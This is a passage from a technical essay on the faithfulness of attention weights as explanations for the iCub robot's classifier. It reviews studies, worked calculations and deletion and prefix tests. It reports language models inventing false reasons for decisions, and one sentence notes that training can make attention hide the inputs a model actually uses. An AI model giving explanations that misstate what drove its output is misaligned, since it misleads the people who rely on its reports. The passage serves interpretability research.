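Newer language models make far fewer of these errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each model received scores from SHAP, a method that gives every feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a feature's influence correctly in 98.6% of cases, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini.

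When models got the direction wrong, they usually presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For a third of the students in one dataset, the three most important features all counted in the student's favour. Two of the models invented problems for these students, such as past challenges for students who had never failed a class. Llama 3 had done much the same with the series that had no spike. In both cases, the prompt required reasons that the scores didn't contain.

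Fluent wording can also remove useful information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied models that answer questions about a passage. They presented the most important part of the passage either in a fixed template or in a sentence written by GPT-4o mini. A second language model then predicted how the first would answer a different question. Templates that quoted a whole sentence raised the second model's accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, while GPT-4o mini's versions raised it by only 1.7 to 2.4 points. Templates that quoted single words hardly helped, so the amount of context probably matters more than the style. A cue that names only "the end" gives very little context, however it is worded.

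One safeguard is to limit the language model's task. The software *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses a language model to describe scores from established explanation methods, not to produce its own explanation of a classifier's decision. But Pourghasem's prompts were also limited to describing scores, and Llama 3 still invented important steps, so it is safer to check the finished text.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built such a check. A language model extracts the importance, direction of effect and value that each text gives for every feature. Ordinary code compares these details with the SHAP scores and lists the errors, and the model that wrote the text revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of texts with errors by 90%. The extraction can also be wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same approach and found the extraction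 fully correct for 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand.

This procedure compares the text with the scores, so it works only if the scores describe the classifier correctly. If the end of the input had the highest weight but the answer depended on the beginning, the false sentence "My answer depended on the end" would pass. To catch this error, a checker would also have to compare the verb "depended" with the tests that the program had run.

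For iCub, I would keep the templates. Even if the robot can name two regions or say that no part stood out, about ten sentences cover every case, and a designer can check them all. The main disadvantage is repetition, and Feldhus and colleagues' participants wanted more varied sentences from the templates (4.25 out of 5). A language model could write several versions of each sentence in advance, and a person could remove the ones that change the claim. For example, "I gave the end the most weight" could become "The end got the most weight from me", but not "The end settled it" unless the program has run a prefix test.

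## Why a high weight may not mark what mattered

"I gave the end the most weight" is a safe sentence because it only repeats what the program read from the network. But most listeners will take it to mean that the end mattered for the answer. They can be wrong for several reasons, depending on the network's design. iCub's design avoids some of them but has a serious problem with frames that look alike.

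### Frames that look alike

Suppose a program replaces the attention weights of n frames with uniform ones. The weighted sum u = Σ c_i v_i then becomes the plain average of the values, v̄, and the difference between the two is

u − v̄ = Σ (c_i − 1/n) v_i

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the differences c_i − 1/n add up to 0. Subtracting v̄ from every value therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

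u − v̄ = Σ (c_i − 1/n)(v_i − v̄)

A frame adds to this sum only if its weight differs from the uniform weight and its value differs from the average value. If a speaker sits perfectly still, all the values are the same. The network could then put 90% of the weight on the last frame without changing the answer.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, gives the largest possible change:

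|u − v̄| ≤ √(Σ (c_i − 1/n)²) × √(Σ |v_i − v̄|²)

The first factor is the distance between the actual weights and uniform ones. The weights in iCub's ten-frame sequences have a standard deviation of 0.0055, so this distance is typically √10 × 0.0055, or about 0.017. It would be 0.95 if one frame had all the weight.

The second factor is √10 × s, where s is the typical distance between a frame's value and the average value. Multiplying the two factors shows that attention moves the result by at most 5.5% of s in a typical sequence. s is probably small, because Bečková and colleagues report that the embeddings of the ten frames are usually quite similar. In a sequence that only just triggers a cue, with three frames at a weight of 0.12, the limit rises to about 13% of s.

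The hyperbolic tangent that follows in iCub's network can shrink this difference but not enlarge it. So for most ten-frame sequences, uniform weights would give the same answer unless two classes were almost tied. That fits the finding that the network classifies equally well without frame attention. Longer utterances may have more uneven weights and more varied frames, so the limit on the difference could be much higher for them.

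### Values that differ more than the weights

Even if the weights are almost uniform, some frames can matter much more than others. Suppose a program removes frame i from the sum and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1 again. The result changes by

c_i / (1 − c_i) × (u − v_i)

The first factor depends only on the frame's weight. Most of iCub's weights lie within two standard deviations of the mean, between 0.089 and 0.111, so this factor usually stays between about 0.098 and 0.125. The second factor is the difference between the result and the frame's own value, which can be close to zero for one frame and very large for another. The values therefore largely determine which frame has the greatest effect, but the cue program doesn't read them.

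For example, suppose each frame's value is a single number, positive for "robot" and negative for "left". A speaker faces the robot in nine of ten frames, each with a value of +1, and glances sharply to the left in frame 2, which has a value of −3. Frame 9 has the highest weight, 0.12, frame 2 has the lowest, 0.09, and the other eight share the rest. The weighted sum is 0.64. If one frame is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the result is 0.59 without frame 9 and 1.00 without frame 2. Removing frame 2 therefore changes the sum about seven times as much as removing frame 9, even though frame 2 has the lowest weight.

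(In iCub's real network, removing a frame would also change the query and with it all the other weights. The calculation leaves this out.)

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in BERT, a transformer that processes text. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to and compared the products with the weights alone. The standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged 22% of their mean across BERT's 144 attention heads, while the standard deviation of iCub's weights is only 5.5% of their mean. If the lengths of iCub's value vectors varied even half as much as BERT's, they would affect the ranking of the frames more than the weights do.

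In BERT, the attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies often offset each other. The marker that separates two passages of text gets very high weights in many heads, but its vectors are short, and they tend to be shorter where the weights are higher (a rank correlation of −0.69). So the marker adds little to the result. BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the length of their vectors and hardly at all through their weights. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its weight.

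The length of a value vector is still only a rough guide to a frame's importance. If all the frames of an utterance have long but nearly identical value vectors, removing one frame changes the result very little. The formula above avoids this problem because it uses the difference between a frame's value and the result.

### Steps that contain earlier steps

Both calculations assume that a value describes only its own frame. In a network that places attention on top of a recurrent layer, it doesn't. Suppose the running summary keeps 90% of its previous content at each step and adds the new input:

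h_t = 0.9 × h_(t−1) + x_t

A speaker makes a strong head movement in frame 1, with an input of 3, then keeps still until a slight movement in frame 10, with an input of 1. The summary at step 10 is 3 × 0.9⁹ + 1, or about 2.16. If the network put all its weight on step 10, the program would name the end, even though 54% of that summary came from frame 1.

The same problem affects recurrent networks that read in both directions and transformers with several layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to trace how much each input word contributed to each position in BERT. A word's share of its own position fell steadily in deeper layers, though it usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the added context came from nearby words. If a video transformer mixed its frames this locally, a cue that identifies only a third of an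 utterance might still identify the correct one.

Convolutional networks mix each step only with its neighbours, but the neighbourhood can be very large. iCub's network keeps the steps most separate, because each value comes from one frame.

### Positions that collect weight regardless of content

Transformers often give very high weights to positions that contain almost no information, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token (a word or part of a word) often gets the highest weight in 98% of the attention heads. Image transformers also give very high weights to patches of plain background.

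The usual explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. When nothing in the input is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and training shifts it to where it does little harm. BERT's separator marker, which gets high weights but has short vectors, is an example. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are also useful, because they limit how much the tokens mix and make the model less sensitive to small changes in the input.

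A sink can depend on position more than on meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a fixed, meaningless token in the text during training. This token replaced the first token as the sink when it was near the start of the text, but not when it came after roughly the first 16 tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting parts of the network. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models that lack one of these parts still have sinks, so a fix for one architecture may not work in another.

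Sinks also occur in time-series models. *FLUID* (2026) presents a transformer for irregularly sampled data, with a gate after the softmax to reduce sinks. In its test, the gate lowered average attention on the initial positions only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.249.

A robot with such a network might say "The beginning mattered most" after every utterance, whatever the speaker did. Listeners could easily believe it, since people often look at someone when they start talking to them. A designer can check for the problem by averaging the weights at each position over many unrelated utterances. A peak that remains in the average is probably a sink, because a real peak should move from one utterance to the next.

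iCub's frame attention can't have a sink at a fixed position. A frame's key depends on what the frame shows and not on when it occurs, so two identical frames in the same utterance always get the same weight. A certain kind of frame could still act as a sink, for example one in which the camera has lost the speaker's face.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three frames have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, and the program names the middle. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2, but the beginning and the end have the most weight. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so the decision is the same.

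Brunner and colleagues proved when different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. Suppose there are n weights and each value is a list of d numbers. The weights still add up to 1 if the changes to them add up to 0, and the output stays the same if the values, each multiplied by the change in its weight, also add up to 0. That makes d + 1 conditions on n changes, so if n is greater than d + 1, some nonzero change always satisfies them all. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output, and Brunner and colleagues call the weights "not identifiable".

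iCub's values have 81 entries, so the theorem applies from 83 frames, or about 6.6 seconds of video. Ten-frame sequences are well below that limit. But if the frames are almost identical, very different weights give almost the same output, so short sequences have nearly the same problem in practice. The classifier also reduces the 81 numbers to three class scores. Ten weights that add up to 1 can vary in nine independent ways, so many different sets of weights will usually lead to the same three scores.

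Brunner and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out, and keeping only the first, which they call effective attention. In BERT, whose heads use value vectors with 64 entries, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. The high raw weights on the separator marker in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can be negative, which makes it awkward to put into a sentence. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which keeps the output the same and makes the weights add up to 1.

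The theorem shows that other weights would produce the same output, but the network may be unable to generate those weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only alternatives that the network could generate. This objection also played a large part in the dispute about whether attention can serve as an explanation.

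### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on ten text datasets, mostly using networks that read a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top.

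For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Comparing attention with the effect of leaving out one word at a time gave similar results, from 0.05 to 0.44. But when they replaced the recurrent layer with a simple one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent layer had lowered the agreement because it mixes information from all the words before attention is applied.

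In the second test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In a negative film review, the original weights were high on "waste", which looks like a good reason for the classification. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same.

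Changing the weights did change the answer for one group of texts, the hospital discharge summaries from which a network had decided that the patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in those summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges weaknesses in its tests. Gradients are not a ground-truth measure of importance either, and a long tail of irrelevant words can lower Kendall's τ even if two rankings agree about the top few. But noise can't easily explain the whole result, because the rankings from gradients and from leaving out words usually agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

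In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They checked only whether the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, ignoring any mixing that happened before that layer. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and watched whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings.

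Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny. In networks with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of the texts, which was surprising because these texts typically had ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify its topic.

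They then removed weights, starting with the highest, until the decision changed. If attention ranks inputs well, a few removals should be enough. In recurrent networks with attention over single words, the decision often changed only after most of the weights had been removed, including many very small ones. Ranking the inputs by gradient usually worked better. In every network that mixed its inputs before applying attention, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Convolutional networks, which mix only neighbouring words, changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent ones. Networks without any mixing changed theirs sooner still, and in these attention did about as well as gradients or better.

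In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found but objected to their search for alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace had disconnected those parts and chosen new weights for each text separately. An average film review has 179 words and the classifier gives a single output, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another doesn't make the first false.

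In their own, stricter search, they trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the original but with attention weights as different as possible. This was harder, and the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did, but it still worked. On the diabetes task, for example, the second network had an F1 score of 0.775, the same as the original.

They then tested whether the weights contain useful information by passing them to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. It had to use the weights it was given:

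| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights beat uniform ones on all four tasks, and the alternative weights did much worse on three of them. Ordinary training therefore puts weight on words that help with the task. But a word can be useful to a classifier in general even if a particular answer didn't depend on it. These results give a robot better grounds for saying "The end contained useful evidence" than "My answer depended on the end".

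The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say attention can provide a plausible explanation, but they advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful account of a decision. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and it cites later work arguing that how useful attention is depends heavily on the task. All the experiments were on text, where a single word can determine the answer. This is rare for a single video frame, because the frames next to it look much the same.

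Anyone who controls the training can also teach a model to keep its weights away from the inputs it really uses.

### Repairing the weights

The dispute led to many attempts to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several that change the training, for example by guiding the weights, making them sparse (mostly zero), or adding objectives for individual words. Others, such as those by Kobayashi and colleagues and Brunner and colleagues, leave the network unchanged and correct the weights afterwards.

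For classification, a more direct fix is to scale each time step's weight by how much evidence that step provides for the predicted class. *HealthCAT* (2026) does this with data from wearable sensors. It averages a transformer's attention over the heads in each layer and combines it with a score for how much each time step's representation contributes to the class. MILLET's conjunctive pooling builds the same idea into the prediction.

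*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) builds on MILLET for small devices. Its best-explaining version counts only the strongest time steps for each class and has about 41,000 parameters, compared with MILLET's 424,000. On WebTraffic, a dataset that records which time steps carry the evidence for the class, SEA-Net classified 93.1% of the series correctly, against MILLET's 88.8%. Its explanations also ranked the relevant steps better, scoring 0.765 against 0.681, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Across 85 other datasets, however, it was slightly less accurate than MILLET (81.0% against 82.7%).

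Class evidence adds little to a network's size. When Rehman and Mondal replaced MILLET's explanatory part with a plain average, they removed only 1,041 parameters, a quarter of one per cent. For a robot like iCub, the main work would be retraining and testing the network.

This repair corrects for the size and direction of the values but not for mixing between time steps. SEA-Net's filters have gaps between their inputs, so a filter with five inputs can span 65 time points. The network has six blocks of these filters, some much wider, so information can in principle travel across the entire 1,008-point series. The evidence at one time step may therefore come partly from a distant one, although nearby steps probably contribute most.

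Rehman and Mondal also found that AOPCR, the score Early and colleagues used in their removal test of MILLET, changed by a factor of 4.9 when they kept the architecture and code the same and changed only the amount of training. AOPCR values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even a difference within one study may reflect how the networks were trained.

### Comparisons on time series

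Two studies from 2026 compared attention with other importance scores on time series. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, used four artificial datasets in which they knew the important time points. They measured how well each method found them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get a value that depends on the dataset:

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
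|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Attention did no better than chance on any of them. The attention weights came from a transformer, while integrated gradients and most of the other methods explained a convolutional network, so part of the difference may be due to the networks. But Grad-SAM ("attention with gradients") used the same kind of transformer and did far better. The attention weights evidently became more informative once the method accounted for how the output responds to them.

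There was no such improvement on real data. For recordings of brain activity during sleep, machine noise and animal sounds, Pandey and colleagues kept only the time points that a method ranked highest, retrained several networks on them and measured the accuracy. A higher score means the method kept more useful points. Over the top 20% of points, attention scored 9.28 for the sleep recordings, against 9.33 for random scores and 14.24 for integrated gradients. For machine noise, it scored 9.60, against 8.89 and 14.76. Grad-SAM also stayed close to the random scores. The ranking of the methods depends on the data, since for animal sounds attention scored 9.75, more than integrated gradients (8.34), which did worse than random. Because the researchers retrained the networks, this test measures which time points are useful in general more than which ones the original network used.

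Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, studied forecasting instead of classification. They explained the predictions of MOMENT, a large pretrained model, by ranking the 128 most recent time steps. Then they replaced the top-ranked steps with average values. A method passed for a given point in the forecast if this changed the forecast noticeably, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked steps. The table gives the percentage of passes:

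| Dataset | Random scores | Attention | Integrated gradients | NVExplain's main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial monitoring | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Flu-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 96.3 |

Attention was slightly worse than random on two datasets and slightly better on a third. On the weather data it beat integrated gradients, but another of the study's measures gives reason to doubt this result. Li and colleagues also removed steps progressively, starting once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom. On three of the four datasets, including weather, removing the steps that attention ranked lowest changed the forecast more on average than removing those it ranked highest.

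However, attention took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset, while integrated gradients took between 52 and 259 seconds. A robot in conversation couldn't wait that long, but iCub's network is far smaller than MOMENT, so integrated gradients would take much less time on it.

Each study introduces a new method and finds that it performs best, so the researchers had little reason to make attention perform as well as it could. Neither study tested a network like iCub's, in which every value comes from a single frame. The results are a good reason to distrust raw attention weights from a transformer, but they are weaker evidence about simpler designs.

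### When a high weight is a fair guide

The experiments on text suggest that attention works best when each value describes one time step, or a few neighbouring ones, and a short, distinctive event decides the answer. The diabetes summaries, with their few telltale words, are the clearest case. For a robot, the equivalent would be a speaker who sits still and turns their head sharply once, provided the network assigns clearly uneven weights. If replacing those weights with uniform ones changes the answer, the designer has good reason to believe that attention contributed to the original answer.

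A high weight is a poor guide to which time steps mattered when the evidence is spread over the whole sequence, when the network has mixed information across steps before applying attention, or when the same position gets the highest weight every time. It is also largely uninformative if the classifier works equally well with uniform weights.

iCub's network falls between these cases. Its values come from single frames and its weights can't favour a fixed position, which puts it ahead of most transformers and recurrent networks. But on ten-frame sequences the weights are so even that they barely affect the result, and differences between the values probably matter more. A high weight there is weak evidence that the answer depended on the named part. On longer utterances the weights might be more informative, but somebody would have to measure them first.

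## Checking a cue against the classifier

To find out whether a cue is true, a developer has to run the classifier again on altered input and see what happens to its answer. Claims about dependence, timing and attention each need a different alteration. The developer can run these tests after the conversation if the robot saves the frames, its answer and the region it named.

### A test for each claim

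To test dependence, the developer deletes the frames in the named region and runs the classifier on the rest. If the answer changes, it depended on that region. The developer also records the class probabilities, because confidence may fall from 95% to 60% without changing the answer.

In iCub's network, the developer should delete the frames from the input rather than only set their attention weights to zero, because frames with zero weight would still influence the query.

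If a decision was close, deleting almost any third of the utterance may change it, so the developer also deletes random regions of the same length. Over many utterances, deleting the named region should change the answer more often than deleting a random one.

Deleting a region tests whether it was necessary for the answer, and deleting everything else tests whether it was sufficient. *CAMAL* (2026) applies a finer version of both tests to image classifiers, removing or inserting pixels in order of their attention and tracking the model's confidence. With only three regions, both tests take six extra runs in total, three that each delete one region and three that each keep only one.

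To test timing, the developer runs the classifier on every prefix. If y_t is the answer after the first t of k frames, the answer settles at

T = the smallest t for which y_t = y_(t+1) = … = y_k

This resembles the "minimal prediction length" in early classification, where the goal is to classify a sequence before it is complete. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017) describes it as the prefix length that is enough for a good prediction. *Early Time-Series Classification Algorithms* (2022) explains one way to estimate it, by finding the point after which a training series keeps the same nearest neighbours.

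Early classification is much harder than checking a cue, because the system has to answer before it knows what comes next. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) gives the example of a system that recognises the word "cat" and has to retract its answer when the word turns out to be "cattle". A cue comes after the utterance, when all the classifier's later answers are known, so the developer only has to look up when they stopped changing.

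To test attention, the developer replaces every frame's weight with 1/k, where k is the number of frames, leaves the rest of the network alone and recomputes the answer. If the answer stays the same, the differences between the weights didn't determine it.

A network might never produce the altered weights itself, but this objection matters less for iCub, whose weights are already nearly uniform, than for a network that usually puts most of its weight on a few steps.

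### Three tests on one utterance

In this ten-frame example, positive evidence favours "robot" and negative evidence favours "left". The speaker's gaze starts on the robot, drifts slightly left, moves sharply left in frame 8, then returns to the robot.

| Frame | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence | Running total | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +2 | +0.18 | +0.18 | Robot |
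| 2 | 0.09 | +2 | +0.18 | +0.36 | Robot |
| 3 | 0.09 | +2 | +0.18 | +0.54 | Robot |
| 4 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | +0.45 | Robot |
| 5 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | +0.36 | Robot |
| 6 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | +0.27 | Robot |
| 7 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | +0.18 | Robot |
| 8 | 0.12 | −3 | −0.36 | −0.18 | Left |
| 9 | 0.13 | +2 | +0.26 | +0.08 | Robot |
| 10 | 0.12 | +1 | +0.12 | +0.20 | Robot |

The last three weights average 0.123, just above the threshold of 0.12, so the robot names the end. The next table gives the result of each test, with the remaining weights rescaled as in the earlier examples.

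| Test | Total | Answer | Supports "the end"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the end | +0.29 | Robot | No |
| Keep only the end | +0.05 | Robot | Yes, narrowly |
| Run every prefix | – | Settles at frame 9 | Yes |
| Make the weights uniform | +0.20 | Robot | No |

The cue passes the timing test but fails the deletion test. The glance in frame 8 changed the classifier's answer from "robot" to "left", and frame 9 changed it back. Without the frames from 8 onward, the answer would still have been "robot".

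Comparison with other regions supports the same conclusion about dependence. Deleting the end changes the total by 0.09, while deleting one of the seven other windows of three neighbouring frames changes it by 0.45 on average. The answer changes to "left" only when frames 1–3 or 2–4 are deleted, so it depended on the beginning.

With uniform weights, the total is exactly the same. As the program reported, the end got more weight than the rest, but its three pieces of evidence (−3, +2 and +1) cancel out, so there was almost no net evidence for the extra weight to amplify.

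For cues about the end, the deletion and prefix tests overlap, because deleting frames 8 to 10 is the same as stopping after frame 7. If that run gives a different answer, the final answer can't have settled before frame 8. So a cue about the end that passes the deletion test always passes the timing test, but the example shows that the reverse isn't true. There is no such rule for cues about the beginning or the middle.

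### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Deleting frames can change the classifier's decision simply because the edited clip looks strange. If the middle of an utterance is deleted, the speaker's head may jump between two frames. Deleting the beginning or the end creates no such jump, so comparing the three regions is slightly unfair.

Some classifiers need inputs of a fixed length, so the developer has to replace the deleted steps with other values. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compares random noise, zeros, local averages, inverted values and a range of constants on four datasets. The tests worked much better for some classes than for others. The researchers think this is because a classifier can learn to associate a replacement value with a particular class, so that inserting the value strengthens the answer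 it was supposed to weaken.

Suppose a developer replaces the deleted frames with black images, and iCub's network has learned that when it can't see a person's face, the person has usually turned away. The black frames would push its answer towards "left" or "right". Cues given with the answer "robot" would then pass the deletion test too easily, and cues given with "left" or "right" would fail too easily.

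An overall pass rate can hide this. In iCub's live sessions, speakers addressed the robot in about 65% of the utterances, so the average would mostly reflect that class. Baer and colleagues suggest a penalty for uneven results. Their basic score compares two runs, one that replaces the most important time points first and one that starts with the least important. It is the average difference between the probabilities that the classifier gives to the original class in the two runs, and ranges from −1 to 1. The adjusted score is

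adjusted score = mean score − half the average difference between classes

If the scores for "robot", "left" and "right" were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and each class had the same number of utterances, the mean would be 0.3. The differences between pairs of classes would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.33, so the adjusted score would be about 0.13. For a robot with three classes, reporting the three scores separately is just as easy and more informative.

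Realistic replacements, such as frames of the same speaker from another utterance, also help. A developer can try several kinds of replacement and rely only on results that agree. Comparing with random regions that get the same replacement partly controls for the effect of the replacement itself.

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete sequences, so that gaps are no longer unusual inputs. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) goes further by masking the supposedly important words and retraining the model on the masked texts. But as in Pandey and colleagues' retraining test, the result depends more on which evidence is useful in general than on what the original network used.

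### Evidence that occurs twice

At 12.5 frames per second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the robot cites the end of the sequence and a developer deletes frames 8 to 10, frame 7 may still show the same head position. The classifier's answer then stays the same even though it was using the end. To check for this, the developer can lengthen the gap a few frames at a time and record when the answer changes. Random regions must grow by the same amount, since a long enough gap will change almost any answer.

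Frames far apart in time can also provide the same evidence, as when the speaker looks at the robot both early and late. The classifier gives the same answer if either look is removed but not if both are, and each look is sufficient alone. Only the combined results show this, because the deletion test alone would have suggested that neither look mattered. A truthful explanation would be "Either the beginning or the end would have been enough".

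### Classifiers that behave oddly on prefixes

A classifier trained on complete sequences may do poorly on short ones for reasons other than the missing evidence. Hossain and Gani (2026) measured this in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, using satellite data on meltwater lakes in Greenland. Each lake drains quickly, drains slowly, freezes over or disappears under snow, and the researchers wanted to know how early in the year a classifier could tell which.

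Hossain and Gani point out that shortened input is "penalized twice" because some evidence is missing and the input no longer resembles the training data. When one part of an existing full-season classifier received data only up to 1 May, it was right for 21.0% of lakes, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on data up to that date did 31.2 percentage points better. Hossain and Gani therefore trained a new model for each of 14 cutoff dates. Their models reached the target F1 score of 80% by 15 July for rapid drainage, but only by 15 September for refreezing.

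A cue about timing is about when one particular network stopped changing its answer. Retraining a new network for every prefix can't reveal this, because it establishes only when the data contain enough information. For a robot, it is better to train one network on sequences of many lengths and then run the prefix test on that network.

Two of Hossain and Gani's precautions are useful in any prefix test. They smoothed their data using only past values, because smoothing over both sides of a time step lets information from the future into the prefix. This lowered performance by at most 1.3 percentage points. They also used F1 instead of recall, the share of a class's members that the classifier finds, because a model can raise its recall for a class just by predicting that class too often.

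iCub's network gives its first estimate after ten frames, so shorter prefixes never occur in use. I would start the prefix test at frame 10 and distrust any earlier answers.

The live results suggest that the test would be worthwhile. Counting all estimates, the network answered "right" in 16% of the cases where the speaker was addressing the robot. Counting only the final estimate for each utterance, it did so in 24%, as Bečková and colleagues report. Short utterances, which produce few estimates, may simply be harder. But the network may also sometimes have had the correct answer and abandoned it towards the end. A record of the answer for every prefix would distinguish the two. (This is a record of changes in the answer, unlike the changes in the weights that Freeman and colleagues tracked as a chat grew.)

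### Cells that die and cells that divide

The cell study by Bürger and colleagues shows how attention and deletion can give conflicting results. Their transformer takes a microscope video of a cancer cell, with one frame every 30 minutes, and predicts whether the cell will die or divide. The video stops just before either event. Bürger and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all correctly classified cells and rescaled the averages so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

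For dividing cells, attention peaked at the final frame and was 0.62 one frame earlier. For dying cells, it peaked five frames before the event and was still 0.88 at the final frame. A program like iCub's could easily say "The end mattered most" about either kind of cell.

The researchers then tested the model on cells treated with the chemotherapy drug cisplatin, cutting frames from the end of each video or keeping only the last few:

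| Frames the model received | Recall, dying cells | Recall, dividing cells |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.955 | 0.963 |
| All but the last 5 | 0.96 | 0.851 |
| All but the last 50 | 0.893 | 0.342 |
| Only the last 5 | 0.687 | 0.942 |
| Only the last 80 | 0.946 | 0.96 |

(I calculated the 0.96 for dying cells in the second row, and the 0.96 for dividing cells in the last, from the reported averages of the two recalls.)

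The model still recognised 89% of the dying cells without the last 50 frames, which cover 25 hours. Although attention was high in those frames, the explanation "The end mattered most" is false for most of these cells if it means that the model needed the end.

However, the steady recall of 0.893 for dying cells may partly reflect the model defaulting to "dying" when it lacks evidence of division. With the same 50 frames missing, the model recognised only 34% of the dividing cells and classified the other 66% as dying. A model that always answered "dying" would have a recall of 1 for dying cells.

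Cutting only the last five frames gives a more convincing result. Those frames cover roughly the stretch where attention to dying cells was highest, yet removing them didn't reduce recall for dying cells. The model also still recognised 85% of the dividing cells, so it wasn't just classifying every cell as dying.

For dividing cells, the last five frames were nearly sufficient, with a recall of 0.942, but they weren't necessary for most cells, since recall without them was 0.851. The model missed most dividing cells only when the last 50 frames were removed. Whether it needed "the end" of a video therefore depends on how many frames that covers. The last third of a 150-frame video is 50 frames, but in a short video it might be just a few.

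Bürger and colleagues had randomly hidden the last 10% to 50% of some videos during training, so the shortened videos were not entirely new to the model. This makes the results more trustworthy than those of an ordinary deletion test. But they are averages over many cells, and the set of cells differs slightly from row to row because the researchers left out videos that were shorter than the cut. To check the cue for a single cell, a developer would have to compare the model's answers for that cell with and without the end of its video.

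### Scoring the factors that an explanation cites

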